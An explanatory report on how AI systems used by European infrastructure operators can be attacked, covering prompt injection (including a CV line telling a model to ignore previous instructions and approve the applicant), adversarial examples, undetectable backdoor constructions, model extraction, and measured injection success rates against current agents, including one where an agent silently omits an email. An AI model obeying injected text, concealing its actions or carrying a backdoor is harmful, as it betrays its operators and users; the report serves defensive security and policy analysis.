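# The vulnerability of AI systems to cyberattack and the security of national and European digital infrastructure

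## What an AI system is made of and where it meets public infrastructure

Artificial intelligence (AI) security is a branch of cybersecurity that studies how attackers can make an AI system give wrong results, leak information or act against its owner's wishes, and how to prevent this. For years it interested mainly academics. It has become a matter of public policy in Europe because power companies, telecoms operators, hospitals and government offices now run AI systems or buy equipment that contains them, and a failure at one of these organisations affects people who have never heard of the software.

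An AI model is a trained program, stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a photograph into a label, a row of sensor readings into a forecast, or a question into a paragraph. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, accounts and tools that make it usable. These parts usually belong to several different firms.

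### One system, layer by layer

In an ordinary arrangement, a regional water company might buy an AI assistant for its customer office. The assistant sorts messages about leaks and bills, drafts replies, and opens a repair order when someone reports a burst pipe. It runs on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in response.

The bottom layer of the system is the training data, the examples from which the model's developer computes the weights. For a language model this means an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, written by people the developer has never dealt with. The developer gathers it, sometimes with help from firms that sell or label data. The water company has no part in this unless it hands over its old correspondence so that a supplier can adapt the model to its vocabulary, which carries its own risk. *Principles for the Secure Integration of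 Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in six other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, warns operators that process data may persist in statistical form inside a model after training and may become accessible there.

The next component is the weights, which the developer's training software adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes them by hand, and it is very hard to identify the ones responsible for a particular answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, in which case the water company sends out every customer letter and receives a draft back. The developer can also publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. With hosted access, the developer can repair or otherwise change the model overnight, and the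 customer cannot look inside it. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but whoever runs it has to fix it themselves. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), frontier capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models, are concentrated in a small number of models that firms develop mainly outside the EU.

The clerks in the customer office see the application. A software vendor or an integrator (a firm that combines other firms' products) makes it. When a letter arrives, the application puts together a text from the vendor's standing instructions (sort this, be polite, never promise compensation), the letter itself and perhaps the customer's earlier correspondence. It sends this text to the model and passes on the result. Because the model receives the vendor's instructions and a stranger's words together, the system is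 exposed to prompt injection, in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

So far the assistant can only write. To open a repair order, it needs tools, which are connections to other programs, and an account in each program with permission to do certain things. With these it becomes an AI agent, a system that takes actions. The tools often belong to yet other vendors, while the water company's own IT staff or their contractor grant the permissions. Much of the possible damage depends on these tools and permissions. A mistake by an assistant that can only read one mailbox is a nuisance, but the same mistake can become a data leak if the assistant also has access to the customer database and the right to send mail.

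All of this usually runs on computers that the water company or its vendor rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. The cloud provider controls the machines, the network between them and the separation of one customer's data from another's, but it does not decide what the assistant may do.

The last layer is the water company. Its managers choose the supplier and decide whether a clerk reads each draft before it goes out. Its staff may or may not notice when repair orders pile up for pipes that are not broken. Under the EU's AI Act, the company is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its work, and the firm that developed the system or placed it on the market is the provider. The law determines the obligations of each.

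According to CISA and its partners, an operator can buy a finished AI system, have a vendor tailor an existing one, or build one in house. They say that only a system built in house gives the operator "complete control over its design and implementation", and even that is probably an overstatement, since a firm that builds its own application will often start from somebody else's model on rented hardware. They advise operators to ask vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains, where the model runs, whether the vendor trains on the operator's data, and how to switch the AI off. This advice suggests that vendors don't provide these things as standard. An operator can also acquire an AI system without intending to, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. These devices may need an internet connection to work.

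### What counts as digital infrastructure

In EU law, "digital infrastructure" has a narrow meaning. It is one of the sectors covered by NIS2, the 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of critical sectors, which each member state must write into its own law. The sector consists of telecommunications, core internet services (such as the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use), cloud services, data centres, and trust services, which provide things like electronic signatures and digital certificates.

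In ordinary use, the term also covers everything public that stops working when those services do. The NIS2 directive is a good guide to this broader meaning. It covers 18 sectors, of which eleven count as highly critical: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, ICT service management (firms that run other organisations' IT), public administration and space. The other seven are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers such as social platforms, and research. Organisations in these sectors that fall under the directive are classed as either "essential" or "important" entities. The classification depends on factors such as size, sector and criticality, according to *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

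Two incidents in 2025 showed how the wide sector depends on the narrow one. In June, a disruption at Google Cloud took down a range of platforms and applications that relied on it, and in October an outage at Amazon Web Services interrupted thousands of websites and online services. *NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026), ENISA's yearly comparison of how well prepared the critical sectors are, cites both cases as evidence of this dependence. It also describes how trust passes down a supply chain, so that an organisation that trusts a vendor implicitly trusts everyone the vendor trusted to write its code or host its data. For the water company's assistant, that means trusting the cloud provider, the model's developer and, one step further back, whoever wrote the training data.

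Preparedness varies along that chain. Skritaite and colleagues rate the cybersecurity of telecommunications and trust services as highly mature, with cloud and data centres a step below. Around half of the cloud and data centre providers in their survey reported that they record risks without systematically ranking or treating them. Public administration, which is new to this kind of regulation, scores low to moderate, and drinking water and waste water are among the weakest sectors. Firms in ICT service management, which are likely candidates to install and maintain an AI assistant for a small utility or a town hall, are only moderately mature and fall in the study's "risk zone" of sectors whose preparedness lags behind their importance. These ratings cover general cybersecurity rather than AI specifically, but an organisation that struggles to patch its servers is unlikely to keep close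 track of what an AI agent is allowed to do.

### Where the AI sits, and how much of it there is

Industrial engineers commonly sort a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners use this scheme to describe where AI is used in critical infrastructure. They find that the AI near the machinery is typically a small predictive model, which some modern controllers run to spot abnormal readings or balance loads. At the next level up, similar models use the plant's stored measurements to predict when a pump or generator will need maintenance, and some equipment makers build in models that forecast changes in the power grid's frequency. Language models and agents typically run in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

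The agencies present these as examples of established and potential uses and do not name particular plants. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. They also recommend that the plant push its data to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing access to the plant's network. If an operator follows that advice, an attacker who takes over the office assistant can read and send a great deal but cannot open a valve. Cloud-based control systems weaken this separation.

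Public bodies use AI for office work too. Skritaite and colleagues disclose that ENISA used AI tools, under human review, to translate text, edit language and do the first screening of documents for *NIS360*.

The main source of figures on business use of AI is the yearly survey of enterprises with at least ten employees that national statistics offices carry out across the EU. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* breaks the 2025 results down by sector, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports the gap between countries. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the German statistics office Destatis, has more recent figures for Germany, the EU's largest economy.

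| Enterprises with 10 or more employees | Share using AI | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all sectors | 20.0% (7.7% in 2021) | 2025 | data.europa.eu |
| EU, information and communication | over 60% | 2025 | data.europa.eu |
| EU, electricity and utilities | 34% | 2025 | data.europa.eu |
| EU, transport and storage | generally below 12% | 2025 | data.europa.eu |
| Denmark (highest) | 42% | 2025 | The Brussels Times |
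| Romania (lowest) | 5.2% | 2025 | The Brussels Times |
| Germany, all sizes | 37% (26% in 2025) | 2026 | Destatis |
| Germany, 50 to 249 employees | 49% | 2026 | Destatis |
| Germany, 250 or more employees | 73% | 2026 | Destatis |

AI use is well above the EU average in utilities and in information and communication, two sectors that the others depend on. The German figures also suggest that the average understates AI use in critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission, NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large entities, and those are the firms that use AI most.

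The survey counts a firm that uses one speech recogniser the same as a firm that lets AI agents operate freely on its network. It covers only enterprises, so it leaves out ministries and town halls. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports a higher figure, 42% for small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, but that Eurobarometer poll also counted software for scheduling and supervising staff, some of which contains no AI, and most of the users were still experimenting.

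Destatis found that German firms using AI most often use it for marketing or sales (35%), administration and management (31%) and accounting or finance (28%). This fits the split between plant and office. For now, infrastructure companies seem to be adopting AI mostly in their offices, which also receive mail and documents from strangers.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The term "AI cyberattack" can mean an attack that uses an AI model, for example to find flaws in ordinary software or write convincing fraudulent mail, or an attack on an AI system itself. The European Commission's action plan distinguishes between the two and mostly covers attacks that use AI, urging member states and operators to patch faster and get the basics of security right. It covers data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) and prompt injection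 more briefly, as AI-specific risks to assess under the AI Act.

That emphasis is understandable. Skritaite and colleagues judge that AI has so far helped attackers sooner than defenders, and they expect operators to face several waves of attack at once. But attackers who use AI still usually get in through weaknesses that defenders already know, such as an unpatched server, a stolen password or an employee who clicks a malicious link. AI makes these attacks faster and cheaper, so faster patching is a sensible response.

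An AI system gives attackers a way in that did not exist before the organisation installed it. The water company can have every server up to date and still lose its customer data because of a sentence in a letter. There may be no patch, since the weakness can lie in the model's weights or in how it handles text, and the company may not own the model. Attacks on AI therefore raise harder questions about responsibility, and they are the main subject here. Attacks that use AI matter where they change the security of infrastructure or make it unclear who was in control. The two categories overlap, since an attacker can use one model to write the text that misleads another, and an agent under an attacker's influence is both the target of an attack and a means of carrying one out.

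### Three questions and the evidence for each

Theory can show whether a weakness in an AI system follows from the way models work or from careless engineering, and therefore whether anyone can expect to fix it. Experiments measure how often a given attack succeeds against a given model with given defences. Because researchers choose the attack and the setting, a laboratory success rate does not apply directly to a water company.

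In liability law, control of a risk means the power to decide whether and how a danger arises, and it is one reason for making a party bear the loss. Different parties control the layers of an AI system, so each has part of that power. Incidents in real use show who was able to stop an attack and who did, at least where the attack was noticed and made public. Legal scholars disagree about who should count as being in control, but the law in force determines who must take precautions, report or pay.

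NIS2 leaves supervision to national authorities, but a water company's cloud provider may be in another member state and the developer of its AI model on another continent. Official statistics show which sectors attackers hit and how often, as far as victims report it. The authorities' record in past crises shows whether warnings and help crossed borders in time. The European Commission argues that without computing power, models and data infrastructure of its own, Europe will remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere". The Commission was making a case for investment, but the dependence is real for any operator whose assistant stops working when a foreign supplier withdraws the model.

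## Why AI systems are open to attack in theory

The water company's assistant receives its vendor's instructions and a stranger's letter as one text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again until a reply or a command to a tool is complete. Nothing in this procedure separates instructions from material to work on. The model usually follows the vendor's instructions because its training made such output likely, but a cleverly written letter can make other output more likely.

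### Orders and data in one sequence

Databases once had a similar problem. Most of them take commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a customer number followed by a command of their own, the database runs that too. Programmers solved this problem, known as SQL injection, with the parameterised query. The application sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database interprets the command before the gap is filled. The text is sent separately, and the database treats it as a value whatever it contains.

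*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that nobody should expect a cure for prompt injection in language models like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, which requires no access to the recruiter's system. A parameterised query would keep the CV's words away from the part of the program that interprets commands, but a language model has no such part. To score a CV, it must let the words affect its prediction, which is also how a hidden instruction works.

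To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to prioritise the vendor's instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that such measures can make an attack harder. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

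He instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it has no dependable way to tell whose words it is acting on. Writing about current models, he says there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection in the way they did SQL injection.

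Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn this intuition into a theorem. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers using a single lookup table, so the word "approve" becomes the same numbers whether the vendor or the applicant typed it. Later layers mix the numbers from different positions, and both the wording of the reply and the choice to call a tool come out of that mixture. Suppose an ideal observer saw the numbers at one point in the model and had to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally common. The observer's error rate would be

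½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how distinct the two kinds of text are at that point, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If they overlap at all, some error remains. According to the theorem, no mechanism working purely inside such a model can guarantee that untrusted text never improperly influences tool calls, refusals and the like.

The impossibility result of Pant and colleagues has a narrow scope. Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their representations clearly overlap in the lookup table that turns tokens into numbers. Deeper in the model, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. The property they show to be unattainable is also strict. It requires the model's refusals and tool calls to stay exactly the same when someone re-encodes a message, for example with look-alike characters. A model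 that rejected a legitimate but oddly spelled message would violate this property even if it had followed no injected instruction. Their argument about markers seems stronger. A label inside the prompt, such as "the following is only data", reaches the model as tokens through the same channel as the attacker's text, so it cannot separate data from instructions as a parameterised query does.

Filters placed in front of the model have limits too. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves one for filters that rewrite dangerous prompts into safe ones. If such a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and responds smoothly to small changes in the input, at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe must pass through unaltered. A prompt on the border may do little harm, though, and the proof does not cover systems that can reject input outright.

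### Restricting the system when the model cannot be fixed

A company doesn't have to make the model trustworthy if it limits what the model's output can trigger. The theory supports this, because Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead. They also exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or that block untrusted text from reaching the computations that control actions. "Never" therefore applies only to current language model designs and to defences inside them.

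David C likewise recommends safeguards in ordinary software over attempts to keep malicious text out. One rule he likes, from a discussion on social media, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. At the water company, anybody may report a burst pipe, so the assistant may open a repair order after reading a stranger's letter. A stranger may not look up another customer's address, so the assistant must not be able to do so while it handles the letter. If the assistant needs to consult the sender's own account, something other than the model has to establish who the sender is. The restriction also has to last as long as the letter remains in the model's input, because the hidden instruction stays there too.

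The person who suggested the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, are meant to recover some of those capabilities.

Restricting what an AI system can do can prevent harmful actions but does little to protect the system's judgements. A rule in ordinary code can guarantee that the assistant never sends mail outside the company, whatever a letter contains. But the recruiter's model has no tools to remove, and its only output is the score that the applicant wants to change. The recruiter can have a person read the CVs or stop using the score, but either choice loses much of the benefit of the model. The same is true of an assistant that ranks leak reports by urgency. With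 today's models, prompt injection therefore cannot be fully fixed wherever an organisation relies on a model's judgement of a stranger's text.

The attack enters at the application layer, where the software combines the texts, and takes effect in the model. A defender who relies on the model would have to verify that no letter, in any wording, language or encoding, leads to a forbidden action. If the defence relies on permissions instead, the water company or its contractor has to check a finite list of actions and keep track of which texts have reached the model, which is ordinary security work that does not require access to the weights.

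### Many small changes in the same direction

The small predictive models near a plant's machinery don't take instructions, but an attacker can still mislead them with an adversarial example, a slightly altered input. The attacker looks for a change η (a list with one number for each input value) that solves

maximise J(x + η, y), with every entry of η between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, and J measures how wrong the model is. The limit ε keeps the change small.

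*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why adversarial examples are easy to find, starting with the simplest kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the score the most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

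A simple model might score a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. If the weights average 0.1 in size and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, each pixel changes the score by only 0.001 on average. But the attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that every change raises the score, for a total of 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a rise from −5 to +5 takes its confidence from 0.7% to 99.3%. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore perform well on noisy pictures and fail on a picture designed to mislead it.

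Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances to be open to attack, partly because designers choose components that make training easy. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes each pixel by ε in that direction. The method requires the model's weights, but an attacker without them can often build a substitute model and attack the original with examples that fool the substitute, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

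None of this proves that adversarial examples are inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network can represent a function that resists them, although training is not guaranteed to find one. When they also trained a network on adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% in a test with handwritten digits. Operators can also let a model answer "don't know" on doubtful inputs if a person is available to review them.

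The score moves by 10 only if the attacker controls all 10,000 inputs. An attacker who controls 100 sensors out of 10,000 can move it by about 0.1 within the same limit. An adversarial attack on a plant's fault detector is therefore much harder than one on a public website that accepts uploaded pictures, unless the attacker already controls the plant's data feed or the few inputs within reach have unusually large weights.

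An attacker changes the input to exploit the model's weights. To rule this out, a defender would have to verify that no permitted change to an input alters the answer. For a linear model this takes one calculation, because the formula gives the worst case exactly. Deep networks have no such shortcut, and checking just the corners of the permitted region in the example would mean testing 2^10,000 inputs. A defender can instead average the model's answers over many randomly perturbed copies of an input, which guarantees that changes up to a chosen size do not alter the averaged answer. Accuracy falls as that size increases.

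### Backdoors

An attacker can build a weakness into a model before its owner starts using it. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes or supplies training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with the response the attacker wants, and the model learns the connection. The result is a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is impossible to reconstruct. If a given number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

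The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. These inputs are hard to get. Kaneko says that in practice they come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, so the defender may obtain them only after the damage is done. A water company that rents access to a hosted model has neither the weights nor the inputs.

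The problem is worse when the attacker is the firm that trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on customer records it held back from training and finds it highly accurate. The firm then sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits in the amount they request. The paper proves that the firm can do this in a way that no feasible test reveals.

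One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. In a signature scheme, the signer has a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest firm adds a signature checker to the model, which treats part of every input as a message and the least important digits as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the normal answer. When an input carries a valid signature, the model returns whatever answer the firm has chosen. A tester who can only submit inputs and look at answers would have to forge a signature to notice anything. Even someone who finds the checker in the model's full description cannot find an input that sets it off.

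In another construction, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. This construction applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. Each unit in that layer computes a cosine wave of the input. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a slightly different source that has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and reverses the model's answer.

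A client must therefore verify that the random numbers used in training were drawn properly, as well as checking the data, the code and the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. These remedies suit a client who rents computing power for a training method it already understands, but they give little help to a public body that buys a finished model because it lacks the expertise to train one. Further training by the client may not remove the backdoor either, since the original trainer can rewrite any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged.

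*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction hidden in the weights covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that modern pre-trained models are very different. The construction also gives the firm less of an advantage than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that outperform the backdoor.

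Their own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and whose later layers neither exaggerate nor erase small differences too much. With the key, the trainer can take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. An attacker could use this to make a forbidden item look like a permitted one. The distribution of backdoored models is so close to that of honest ones that even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, although nobody can feasibly find them. Even if an investigator found a pair, it would not show that the trainer put it there, which would matter in a dispute over responsibility.

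*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the general approach to classifiers built on the transformer architecture, which language models also use. The only construction with a full proof for language models relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. The evidence for large commercial models therefore mostly concerns hosted access, where the customer sees only inputs and outputs. In that setting, the signature construction shows that customers cannot rule out a backdoor through their own tests.

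### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Except for the detection part of the result by Bogdanov and colleagues, these proofs show that detection would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Several such beliefs were challenged in late 2026.

The signature construction needs the weakest assumption, that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them. Quanta Magazine explains that secure cryptography would be impossible without them, though nobody has proved that any function in use is one-way. The backdoor does not depend on one particular signature scheme. This matters because the US National Security Agency (NSA) called in December 2026 for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026)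 infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the widely used 256-bit elliptic-curve schemes are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. If he is right, people other than its maker might now be able to use a backdoor built on such a scheme. A dishonest trainer starting today would choose a post-quantum signature.

The cosine construction relies on lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a much faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure in certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The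 construction of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices without that structure, so the new algorithm does not undermine its security assumption. Even for the structured lattices in current US standards, CIRG estimates that the new attack would take far more resources than older ones, and the US standards agency NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those standards.

CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The theorems on backdoors need only the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves the underlying problem in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size). A slightly subexponential algorithm is still far slower than a polynomial-time one.

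A variant of the weight-level backdoor for another type of network depends on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture concerns a group of n people in which a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone then secretly picks k of them and makes them all acquainted. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect this when k is well below the square root of n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) stated that nobody knows such an algorithm despite decades of effort, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) built new encryption on the conjecture. The security margin is smaller than for lattices, because searching through small groups of people already solves the problem in time only moderately above polynomial.

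### Getting data and weights out

Extraction attacks recover information contained in a model, whereas the attacks described so far change its behaviour. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and the model may become able to reproduce passages that are unusual or appear many times. The attacker supplies the beginning of such a passage and lets the model continue. If a model adapted on the water company's old correspondence completes a customer's name with the correct ten-digit account number, luck is not a plausible explanation, because a random guess would be right once in ten billion tries. The advice from CISA and its partners about process data that persists in a model addresses this danger.

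An operator can refuse requests that look like extraction, but the information is still in the weights. Differential privacy is a firmer protection. The developer adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, so that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without that record. This usually makes the model less accurate. Because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, a customer cannot confirm it by questioning the finished model and must again verify how somebody else carried out the training. Deleting names and account numbers before handing over the data is simpler, and the water company can do it itself.

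An attacker can steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's servers and copying the file, or work them out from the model's answers. The linear model with 10,000 weights has one more unknown, a constant that it adds to the score. Anyone who can submit inputs and read exact scores can choose 10,001 suitable inputs and solve for all the unknowns. Large networks have billions of weights and cannot be solved so simply, so an attacker would more likely train an imitation on the answers. An imitation may be good enough, since the attacker can use it to prepare adversarial examples for the original. Such attacks target the model layer through whatever interface the provider offers. To rule them out, the provider would have to verify that the answers it gives to all users together, including those who may be cooperating, reveal too little to rebuild the model. Rounding the scores and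 limiting the number of queries make an attack harder but do not guarantee this.

### How often attacks succeed

Most of these proofs show that a bad input exists or that a perfect test is impossible, but they give almost no information about how often failures occur. For example, the ideal observer's error is 1% if trusted and untrusted text overlap so little that TV is 0.98, and one in a million if TV is 0.999998. The theorem holds in both cases, but an operator would treat them very differently. Nobody can derive the figure for a commercial model from its architecture. The observer's error is also not an attack success rate, since a model can misjudge the origin of a word without doing anything harmful.

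An attacker's chance of success also depends on how hard they try. If each malicious letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand letters succeeds is about 63%. Real attackers learn from failures, so their chances should improve with repeated attempts, and a low average success rate in a test with fixed attacks can be misleading. Failed attempts also leave traces. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a run of failed calls may be the first sign of someone refining an attack. The logs can help prevent a successful attack only if someone reads them in time.

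## What controlled experiments measure

Theory shows that some malicious text will get past a language model but not how often, so researchers attack real systems and count the successes. The count depends heavily on how hard they try. Sending a fixed list of known attacks tests whether the developer has already dealt with them. Researchers who study each failure before the next attempt usually succeed much more often, and they get a better idea of what a determined criminal could do.

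### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Until recently, researchers who proposed a defence for language models mostly tested it against attacks that were not tuned to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods they had tuned to each one. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get answers that the developer has forbidden.

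The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes a batch of texts, submits them to the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal and builds the next batch from the best ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In another, the attacking model learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

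Most of the original papers on these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences rely on wording. One marks passages by their origin, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Their attack success rates were as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks but exceeded 95% under adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that scan text for injections. Three let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

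MELON, one of the cleverer defences, runs each task twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they must have come from the document rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. When the researchers gave the attacker a description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker found texts that triggered the harmful action only in the first run.

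These percentages cannot be compared with one another because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure. They also gave their attackers generous computing power and, when testing filters, access to the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger writing to a water company would not see. They accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks. But generous conditions alone cannot explain the gap between near zero and over 90%, so a vendor's low figure from a fixed test set is very weak evidence of security. People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

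### Results for current AI agents

The largest public measurement of indirect prompt injection comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave an AI agent an ordinary job, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and let the participant write part of one document that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

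In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary for the user. A clerk who checks every draft would have seen nothing wrong with that summary.

Participants successfully attacked every model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were higher by scenario, with at least one attack succeeding against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Which developer made a model mattered more than how capable the model was.

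Those models are now old. Gray Swan has held the competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and uses the best attacks as a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 of these attacks. An attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

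Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and the benchmark changes over time. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a July attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. By September the same model scored 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios and Anthropic had changed which safeguards were switched on during the test. Buyers therefore cannot meaningfully compare one developer's July figure with another's September figure.

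Anthropic also reports results against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same scenarios it will later attack. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The last column gives the results with added "probes", software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

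| Model | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker, with probes: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
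| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

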